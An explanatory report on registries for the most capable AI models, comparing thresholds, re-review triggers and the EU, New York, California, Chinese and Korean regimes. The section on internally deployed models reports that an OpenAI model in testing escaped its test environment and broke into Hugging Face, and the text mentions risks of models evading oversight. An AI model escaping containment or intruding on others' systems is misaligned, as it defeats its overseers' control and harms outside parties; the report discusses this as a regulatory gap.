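# A registry of the most capable AI systems: thresholds, changes after registration and re-review

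## What is an AI registry, and what is it for?

An AI registry is an official list of the most capable AI models, or of the companies that make them. Registration carries legal duties such as disclosure, testing or approval. Governments already keep lists of companies, medicines, pesticides, industrial chemicals, dangerous pathogens and nuclear material. Calls to register AI models grew in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and some jurisdictions have since put a form of registration into law.

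"Registry" can also mean a list of algorithms kept mainly to inform the public. New York, Amsterdam and Helsinki keep such registers of the algorithms their city offices use, and *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) discusses a plan for a German national transparency register that would include systems of modest risk. A registry of advanced AI informs the government first and covers a small number of very large models.

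### The basic terms

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists of an architecture, which is the design of the network, and parameters, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. An AI system is the model plus whatever makes it usable: a chat window, the developer's standing instructions, web access and other tools, and safeguards such as filters that block harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

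Legal texts are often vague about the line between an AI model and an AI system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in academic papers and official documents, against 43 for "AI model". This matters because duties fall on whoever provides the listed model or system. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material, it held them at fault rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of their system had elicited the behaviour. A registry that listed only models would have directed investigators to the model's maker instead.

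Developers build a model in stages. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computing power. The model learns patterns from enormous quantities of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data to adapt the model to a task or change how it behaves. A scaffold is software that a developer wraps around a finished model so that it can plan, use tools and act on a computer. It can add abilities without changing the model's parameters. An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model or system can do, or of how it might fail or cause harm. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

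### Notification, registration and approval

Notification is the lightest of three duties the law can impose on a company here. The company reports information to the authority and carries on, as American banks do when they report a transaction above $10,000. Registration is stricter because the company must be on the authority's list before it acts. Corporations register with the states where they do business, for example, but the states do not judge the merits of the business. Under approval, the authority examines the product and may refuse it. A drug maker cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the FDA and the American aviation and nuclear regulators as possible models for approving advanced AI.

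In practice, regulators blur registration and approval. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that some regimes called "registration" work more like licensing. American medical device law uses both. Every manufacturer must register and list its devices before selling them. The lowest-risk devices then face only general controls, while riskier ones may need approval before sale and a factory inspection. The powers officials have when a filing worries them are therefore a better guide to a regime's strength than its name.

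### The 2023 and 2024 proposals

In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about the newest models. They proposed a national registry for large generative models above a threshold of size and capability, set slightly above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. It would be unlawful for individuals, companies and government departments to deploy an unregistered model above the threshold or use its services.

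An inadequate or deceptive filing would lead, at a minimum, to de-registration. That is a serious sanction, because the ban on using unregistered models would leave a de-registered model with no lawful customers. But a developer that described a dangerous model fully and honestly would have complied, and the proposal gives officials no separate power to de-register a model because it is dangerous.

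McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out in detail, with Hadfield again among the authors. They offered example thresholds, any one of which would bring a model onto the list:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data, a token being a word or a fragment of one;
- at least 10¹² active parameters, meaning those the model actually uses while it runs;
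- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the training data came mainly from a high-risk field such as nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biological sequences or cyberattacks, or if the model has demonstrably made it easier to enter such a field.

The thresholds were chosen to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation, with the expectation that regulators would keep revising them.

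The filing would include the company's legal identity and an emergency contact. It would also cover the number of parameters and the training compute (each accurate to within 10 per cent), the amount and type of training data, an outline of the architecture, the hardware, the security around the model, and whether outsiders can download it. Developers would state what the model is for and how they monitor it after release. They would also report the evaluations they had run, but no particular evaluation would be compulsory, so companies would have an incentive to test less in order to have less to report.

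McKernon and colleagues would require the filing before public deployment. They argue that earlier filings would be less reliable, because a developer cannot yet describe the finished model, and that many experimental models never reach the public. They accept that a model could do harm before release, for instance through a leak or a loss of control during testing. This leaves a gap in what the registry covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know especially little about systems that AI companies use only internally, and a registry that required filing only before public deployment would not change that.

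McKernon and colleagues base their 2024 rules for later versions on drug registration, where the FDA lets a manufacturer register different strengths of one medicine together. Developers could group similar models into a family. They would only have to file the name of a new version unless it exceeded the family's most capable member by some margin, such as 20 per cent, in size, training compute, training data or score on a test for a dangerous ability. McKernon and colleagues offer the 20 per cent as an illustration, without deriving it, and say that reliable tests for dangerous abilities did not yet exist. They also suggest fresh registration after two years in one passage and three in another, because better algorithms make newer models stronger at the same size. Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year, even if nothing had changed.

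Only approved officials would see the registry's contents. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and the results of capability tests could show a malicious user what to try. The public would get a search page that shows only whether a given model is on the registry.

That search page matters because customers would do most of the enforcement. Businesses would have to check that any model they use is registered, if it is large enough to qualify, or face fines. American law already puts a similar duty on pharmacies, which must verify that a prescription for a controlled substance comes from a licensed practitioner. McKernon and colleagues aim the rule at makers of phones, search engines and other software, who would then demand proof of registration from AI developers. They see little point in prosecuting ordinary chatbot users. Fines on the developers themselves, set as a share of annual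 turnover, would be a secondary means of enforcement.

The scheme should work best where a company sells access to a model it runs itself. It looks weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The same report acknowledges, in another context, that there is no single point at which to cut off access once such a model has been released.

### What a registry is supposed to achieve

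Every proposal is meant to make the most capable AI systems visible to governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that until recently governments learnt of a new cutting-edge model only when the company announced it or chose to give advance notice. McKernon and colleagues add three more purposes. A registry would help officials enforce the law by showing them which models a rule covers and whom to contact. It would let legislators aim new rules at particular kinds of model. Running it would also require the government to hire and train people who understand the technology.

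Some of these claims are more secure than others. If developers file honestly, a registry almost automatically improves visibility. The claim that it would help with enforcement has a solid precedent in company registration, which requires each firm to name someone who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so that anyone suing the firm knows whom to serve. The claims that it would lead to better rules and more expert officials are less certain, because they depend on what governments do with the information.

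The main objection to a registry is that a list without powers to act protects nobody. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises this objection to the EU's register of high-risk AI systems, which records that a system exists and who provides it but does not constrain how it behaves once it is running. Lists can also be incomplete. Guha and colleagues note that US Customs and Border Protection at first left a heavily used facial-recognition system out of its public inventory of AI uses. An incomplete list may be worse than none because it gives false assurance.

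McKernon and colleagues concede that a registry may be neither accurate nor useful unless non-compliance has consequences, which is why they want the ban on unregistered models and the fines. They still reject licensing and compulsory safety standards within the registry because, they argue, the science of testing AI was too immature in 2024 to know what to require. Like Hadfield and colleagues, they see registration as a first step that supports existing laws, such as export controls and prohibitions on biological weapons, and prepares for later ones.

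A registry can help officials enforce existing rules, since they cannot enforce a rule against a model they don't know about. But the proposers' additional measures only make sure that companies file. They don't set out what the government should do if a filing reveals a danger that no existing law covers, so protection would then depend on a legislature acting in time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* raises the possibility of a stronger design, which would reserve the newest AI chips for developers who submit to oversight. That would bring the scheme much closer to an approval system.

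### Two meanings of "frontier"

Most proposals use the term "frontier" AI, which has two meanings. Toner and Fist distinguished them after a series of workshops by two American research organisations, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security. In the first sense, a frontier model is one at or beyond the current cutting edge, so models lose the label as newer ones overtake them. In the second, it is any model above a certain level of risk. That level stays fixed, so more models pass it as the technology advances, including many far behind the best of their day. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) use the second sense, defining frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety.

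Toner and Fist prefer a threshold that moves with the cutting edge. They worry most about uncertainty over what the newest models can do, and a moving threshold keeps the government's attention on those models. They think such a registry is feasible immediately, whereas compulsory safety tests or licences would need expertise that agencies lacked and might push developers to design around the rules. The case for a fixed threshold is that a model does not become less dangerous when a better one comes out. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon, for example, can still do so.

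Whether the threshold is fixed or moves with the newest models determines how long the list becomes and whether any system ever leaves it. This choice is easy to make by accident. The 2023 proposal set its threshold just above GPT-4 to catch the newest models, but that threshold, like one of 10²⁶ FLOP, stays fixed unless someone changes it.

### Three problems for any registry

The first problem is deciding who must register. A threshold can miss models the rule was meant to cover (under-inclusion), include harmless ones (over-inclusion), or do both at once. Training compute is easy to measure but is only a proxy for what a model can do. There is also disagreement about whether to register models or developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers rather than individual models.

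A model's capabilities can change after a regulator has assessed it. Guha and colleagues warn that a regulator may find a model below the threshold and discover later that fine-tuning, a new way of prompting or a connection to other software has pushed it above. Such changes are now central to how AI improves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from work done after pre-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A registry therefore needs a trigger, an event or measurement that makes a new filing compulsory. The trigger has to catch the changes that matter without requiring a new filing for every update.

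The last problem is re-review, a fresh examination of an entry already on the list. In the 2024 design, the developer checks its own information twice a year and reports whether it is still correct. A government examination costs much more, and someone has to decide what triggers it, how many staff it needs, and whether the model stays on the market in the meantime.

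## Do today's laws register models, systems or companies?

The AI laws in force at the end of 2026, or about to take effect, differ in what they list. The European Union lists models. New York will list companies from January 2027, and China lists services offered to the public. California keeps no list but collects much of the information a registry would hold.

A law can also measure one thing and list another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared for the state's governor, treats rule-making as deciding which entities must meet which obligations, usually by means of thresholds. New York applies its main threshold to a model's training compute, but it will list developers.

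| Law | What the authority lists or receives | Trigger | When | What the public sees | Renewal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Models "with systemic risk" | Capabilities matching the most advanced models (presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP), or a Commission decision | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will meet it, so often before training | A list the Commission must publish | No fixed date; duties last for the model's whole life | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
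| New York General Business Law § 1428 (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | A model above 10²⁶ operations, and $500 million in annual revenue | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | A list of developers, without contact details | Every two years, on transfer of a model, or on material change | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees |
| California SB 53 | No list; reports from developers | A model above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | By release; summaries on internal use every three months | Safety frameworks and release reports | Framework reviewed yearly; new report for a new or substantially modified model | Up to $1 million per violation |
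| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Public services able to sway opinion or mobilise people | The nature of the service | Before public launch | A list of filed services | When the filed details change | Correction orders, suspension of service |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | No list; reports on AI systems | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus further criteria | Over the system's life | No public list | No entry to renew | Up to 30 million won |
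| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | No list; reports from companies | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | While planning and training | Nothing | Continuing reports | Those of the Defense Production Act |

### The European list of models

The EU's AI Act sorts models twice, first by whether they are "general-purpose", meaning able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program trained with ten times that compute would not qualify because it can only play chess.

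Article 51 then classifies general-purpose models as having "systemic risk" if their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that rises as models improve, whereas the 10²⁵ figure stays fixed until it is amended. The Act thus uses both meanings of "frontier". A model that exceeds the fixed figure goes on the list, but its developer can argue for its removal once newer models have surpassed it.

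*Article 52*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. Developers reserve computing power for a large training run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission then. If it falls short, they must keep tracking their compute use during and after training.

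The notice contains little beyond the estimated compute, given to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer reached it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer keeps technical documentation on the model's design, data and testing, and submits it only on request from the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for these models. The design by McKernon and colleagues would require far more information in the filing itself.

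A developer can contest the classification when it files. It must submit evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores, that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because in its view such a model still poses systemic risk. Safeguards count only towards the duty to reduce that risk. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

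Article 52 also requires the European Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no such list appears to be on the Commission's pages, and those pages do not confirm a report that a first list came out in May. The Commission's 30 July announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentioned a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but did not announce a list of models.

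The AI Office nevertheless seems to know which companies it is dealing with. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions. It must have had some working list to decide who should receive those questions. So officials can probably use the registry already, but customers, researchers and other governments cannot yet. Even a published list could omit some older models for a while, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

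The European Commission has had enforcement powers over listed models since 2 August 2026. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, test a model, require changes that reduce risk, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Officials can therefore do considerably more about a worrying filing than the EU scheme's two-line notice suggests.

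The EU will also register AI systems, in a separate database for "high-risk" uses such as border control and law enforcement. A border-control tool could appear in that database because of its use, even if the model inside it is already on the other list for its capabilities. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* say the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027 and August 2028.

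### The American states

New York has enacted a registry of companies. Under § 1428, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will run the register and charge developers a share of its costs.

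The statement gives the developer's business names, addresses, owners and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50 per cent or more, and many such companies will have none. The statute does not require the statement to include any information about the models, such as their names, compute figures or test results. The office may require further information, so its own rules could add these details.

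The daily penalty looks too small to worry the companies it covers. A developer that never filed would owe $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. But the register is part of a wider law, the amended RAISE Act, which also requires safety frameworks, reports at release and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, puts the fines under that law for failing to report, or for reporting inaccurately, at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model.

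New York copied most of those duties from California. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the time it releases such a model, or a substantially modified version, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish a framework for managing those risks, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days.

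California therefore has much of what a registry would contain, but no official list of the companies covered. Officials would have to work out which companies those are from company websites and confidential filings. If a company wrongly believed it was below the threshold, or pretended to be, nobody could notice that it was missing from a list, as a competitor, a journalist or an employee can in New York.

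Illinois joined the other two states in 2026. Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups the three laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A legal commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that the Illinois law names a model's development, as well as its release, as a trigger. It adds that the main disclosure duties in these state laws still arise at release, with internal-use assessments and yearly outside audits as indirect checks on what happens earlier.

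These laws may not last in their present form. According to DWT, a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that burden the industry, and the New York and California laws are prime targets.

### China, South Korea and the repealed federal order

China registers AI services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) apply to services that a company offers to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which publishes lists of the services that have filed. The measures can therefore require a filing for a small chatbot with a large audience but exempt a far more capable model that its maker never offers to the public. The lists suit a government concerned about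 what citizens read, but a reader can learn little from them about who has the most powerful AI.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It applies its strictest safety duties to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet further criteria, such as a serious effect on people's lives and rights. Operators must assess and reduce risks over the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The Act creates no registry of these systems. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would be a negligible expense for a leading developer.

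The United States briefly had a federal reporting scheme. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planning to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report who held the model's parameters and how it had performed in safety tests. Because these duties began at the planning stage and applied whether or not the model was released, the order covered models that SB 53's public reports would not cover. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

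### The case for registering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for regulating companies. They argue partly that training compute is a weak measure of capability. The rest of their argument would hold even if compute measured capability perfectly, because it concerns the problems that arise when a law has to define where one model ends and the next begins.

Developers can fine-tune, combine or scaffold existing models. Requiring full disclosure after every small adjustment would be unworkable, but a looser rule could miss an adjustment that mattered. To avoid this problem, Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. Between those reports, the company would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability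 or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a company owns a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them. A registry of models might list the agent but omit the weaker model.

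One argument for regulating companies rather than individual models compares AI developers to banks. American law approves new medicines one by one because a maker usually can't do anything to make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The law supervises banks themselves because a failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. The comparison fits models that a company runs on its own computers, where it can change the model or its safeguards at any time. It fits open-weight models less well, because a downloaded copy is more like a medicine that has already shipped.

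Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, covering companies that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plan to this year. They expect this threshold to need revising less often than a technical one, since leading companies change more slowly than leading models. A company might try to stay below it by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but American courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and evasion would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. They also discuss a hybrid, in which training one very large model brings the whole company under the law. California and New York both use a version of this, with revenue as a second condition.

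The proposal does not fully solve the problem of definition. A duty to report a decision likely to produce a "substantial" capability gain still requires someone to judge what is substantial, and the company would make that judgment first. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring new capabilities would stay hard. Their better point is that a mistake matters less when the law covers the company. If a law covers models, an error about where a model begins can put the whole activity outside the law, whereas under a law that covers the company, the same error means a missing or late report from a firm that officials already supervise.

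### The case for registering models

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the government could approve AI models as the FDA approves drugs, and lists the conditions that make drug approval work. The first is an identifiable thing to regulate, which for drugs is the molecule, even more than the firm. AI has no such stable unit, since companies throughout the supply chain can alter a model, and it is unclear whether a near-copy of an existing model should count as a new one.

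That is a serious objection to requiring approval, but a weaker one to keeping a register. If officials can forbid a product, a wrong decision about its boundaries can keep a safe product off the market or let a dangerous one through. If they only keep a register, the same mistake produces an unnecessary extra entry or one that needs correcting.

Carpenter and Ezell also explain why officials need a defined unit. Drug regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule. When tests or incidents reveal something new about an AI system, officials have to know which other systems the finding applies to, and they cannot learn that from a list of companies. If a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Frankfurt both report that an AI agent has deleted records, a regulator needs to find out whether the two agents run on the same model. Knowing who developed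 them may not be enough, since each developer sells several models.

Enforcement raises a similar problem, because an order to withdraw or recall something has to name it, and naming the product customers see may not be enough. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the personal data may have remained in the underlying model.

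Models can also outlast or leave the companies that made them. New York's statute partly addresses this by requiring a new statement whenever a frontier model changes owner, but the required statement does not identify the model. A list restricted to large companies will also miss a dangerous model from a small one. In SB 53's findings, the legislature concedes that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and calls for further legislation. Carpenter and Ezell note that more efficient algorithms could let many smaller organisations develop such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the problem of under-inclusion and say they have no very good answer to it.

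A company list works poorly when dangerous capability spreads to many small developers. A model list works poorly when a few large developers keep changing their models, which is the more pressing problem in 2026 because the leading companies update theirs constantly. But open-weight releases are already spreading dangerous capability to many small developers.

### One model, two products

Anthropic's latest release shows why it matters whether a law registers models or systems. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access.

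Under the EU guidelines, the two products should be a single entry. The Commission counts everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, and it does not let safeguards take a model off the list. A single entry is right for the worst case, because the difference between the products would largely disappear if someone stole the parameters or found a way round Fable's safeguards. But a single entry with one compute figure would not show that one version has weaker restrictions and that Anthropic decides who may use it, which are the facts that matter from day to day.

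A list of systems would show that difference. If the safeguards are filters placed around the model, Fable and Mythos are one model and two systems. But a regulator looking only at systems might examine the two separately and miss that a flaw found in one is probably present in the other.

New York's list would name Anthropic but include nothing about either product. Releasing Mythos would not require an updated statement unless it changed the company details on file. California would get more information, because supplying Mythos to selected customers counts as deployment under SB 53, which covers making a model available to any third party unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Mythos may or may not need its own report, depending on whether it is a "substantially modified version". SB 53 leaves developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide this. A single document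 covering both products could satisfy the law.

### A model that never leaves the company

Companies use some of their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release others. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had for six months before its release. Pistillo is most concerned about companies using such models to design and train their successors. An unreleased model can also harm outsiders directly. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model in internal testing escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Huxiu uses the case to argue that the EU Act has a structural gap.

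The gap comes from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Article 3(63), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The duty to notify before training does not close this gap by itself. A developer planning a release has to file early, but one that intends to keep its model in-house could argue that the model will never meet the definition.

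The Commission's guidelines partly close the gap. Under them, a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screened job applicants in Paris would qualify. A model used only to write code for its successor is a harder case, because its link to any product is indirect. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. Pistillo finds arguments on both sides, including exemptions for scientific research and for testing before release, and concludes that the question is open.

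The American state laws handle this case better, mainly because they regulate the company. California's definition covers a developer as soon as it starts training. Large developers must explain how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. New York requires similar summaries, and § 1428 requires a company to register before it develops a frontier model in the state. In both states, the public might not learn that a particular internal model existed, but officials should at least know which companies to ask.

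The revenue threshold is the weak point in these laws. Both states apply their internal-use duties only to developers with $500 million in annual revenue, and New York limits its register to the same group. A well-funded laboratory that kept its best model to itself and sold nothing might have almost no revenue, however much computing power it had. Keeping the model to itself would exempt the laboratory from these duties and also make it hard to observe. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, based on what a company spends or plans to spend, would cover it.

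A registry could avoid most of these failures by registering companies and listing each company's models under its name. American law does much the same for medical devices, requiring makers to register themselves and then list their devices. A company's spending or planned training compute would trigger registration before training began. Each model above the threshold would get its own entry, whether or not the company planned to release it. Versions with different safeguards would be listed under that entry, with a note of who may use them, so Fable and Mythos would appear as separate versions within one entry. The authority would still have to decide when a changed model needs a new entry, but the company would stay registered either way.

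## Does training compute identify the most capable models?

The European Union starts from a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California, New York and South Korea start from 10²⁶. Compute is only an indirect sign of the serious harm that worries legislators. More compute usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more damage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute "only a very imperfect proxy", but considers compute a useful starting point because it is relatively easy to measure.

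### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for using training compute rests on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve in a regular way as developers train them with more computation. Compute thresholds rely on this pattern to identify potentially dangerous models for closer attention. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls this solution "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

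Compute has a practical advantage over any test of ability, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. For most language models the estimate needs only two numbers:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of them (a multiplication and an addition) go into the model's prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

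6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and about a third of California's. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but this model would not make it a frontier developer under California's law. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI growth, gives a similar figure for a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the formula, N counts only active parameters. The formula covers pre-training, so the developer has to add the compute for any later stage that the law counts.

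Officials can check a company's reported training compute against its hardware. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40 per cent of that. The total is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company reported 9 × 10²⁴, that figure would not match its chip records.

Outsiders find training compute much harder to determine. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP but rates only nine of those estimates as high-precision. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to show that compute and capability are correlated, at least among models of similar age, but not to enforce a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9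 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is under the EU threshold, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is over. A registry that relies on compute therefore needs the power to demand records from developers.

### Capable models below the threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of the rate. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly factor at about three, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about four.

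If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log r years. If it falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. If it falls fourfold a year, the same drop takes about 1.7 years.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3, released in February 2025, with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed to match a model falls threefold a year, a developer could match Grok-3 in December 2026 with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the California and New York thresholds. By the second half of 2028, matching it would take less compute than the EU threshold too. This may happen sooner, because Grok-3 seems to have been an inefficient model. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) found that Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, which had the largest known pre-training runs at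 the time, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute.

The rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for training is uncertain. Willison (2026) reproduces a calculation that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Better methods account for only part of that fall, because hardware also became cheaper. But the figure may understate progress on today's models, which are far larger than GPT-2. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the rate might be 60-fold a year, which would produce a tenfold fall in under seven months,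 though commenters dispute this. Threefold a year is a reasonable working figure, but the estimates behind it predate 2026 and the current rate may well be higher.

A highly capable model has already been trained with less compute than the EU threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding. R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For V3, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Epoch AI's list of 33 models includes o1 but not R1.

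#### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating it, so its own training compute can be low. Pistillo and Villalobos treat distillation as one of the loopholes that a compute threshold has to close.

Distilled models may not pick up every skill of the models they learn from, however. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model did better than any earlier open-weight model but far worse than the leading American ones, and distillation may explain the gap. If so, a distilled model could match the leaders on everyday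 work and still lag on some of the skills that worry governments most.

#### Reinforcement learning and computing power in use

Developers usually do reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

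A law can include this stage in the total, as California's does. This does not solve the problem, because a single total counts every operation equally, while an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than one used for pre-training.

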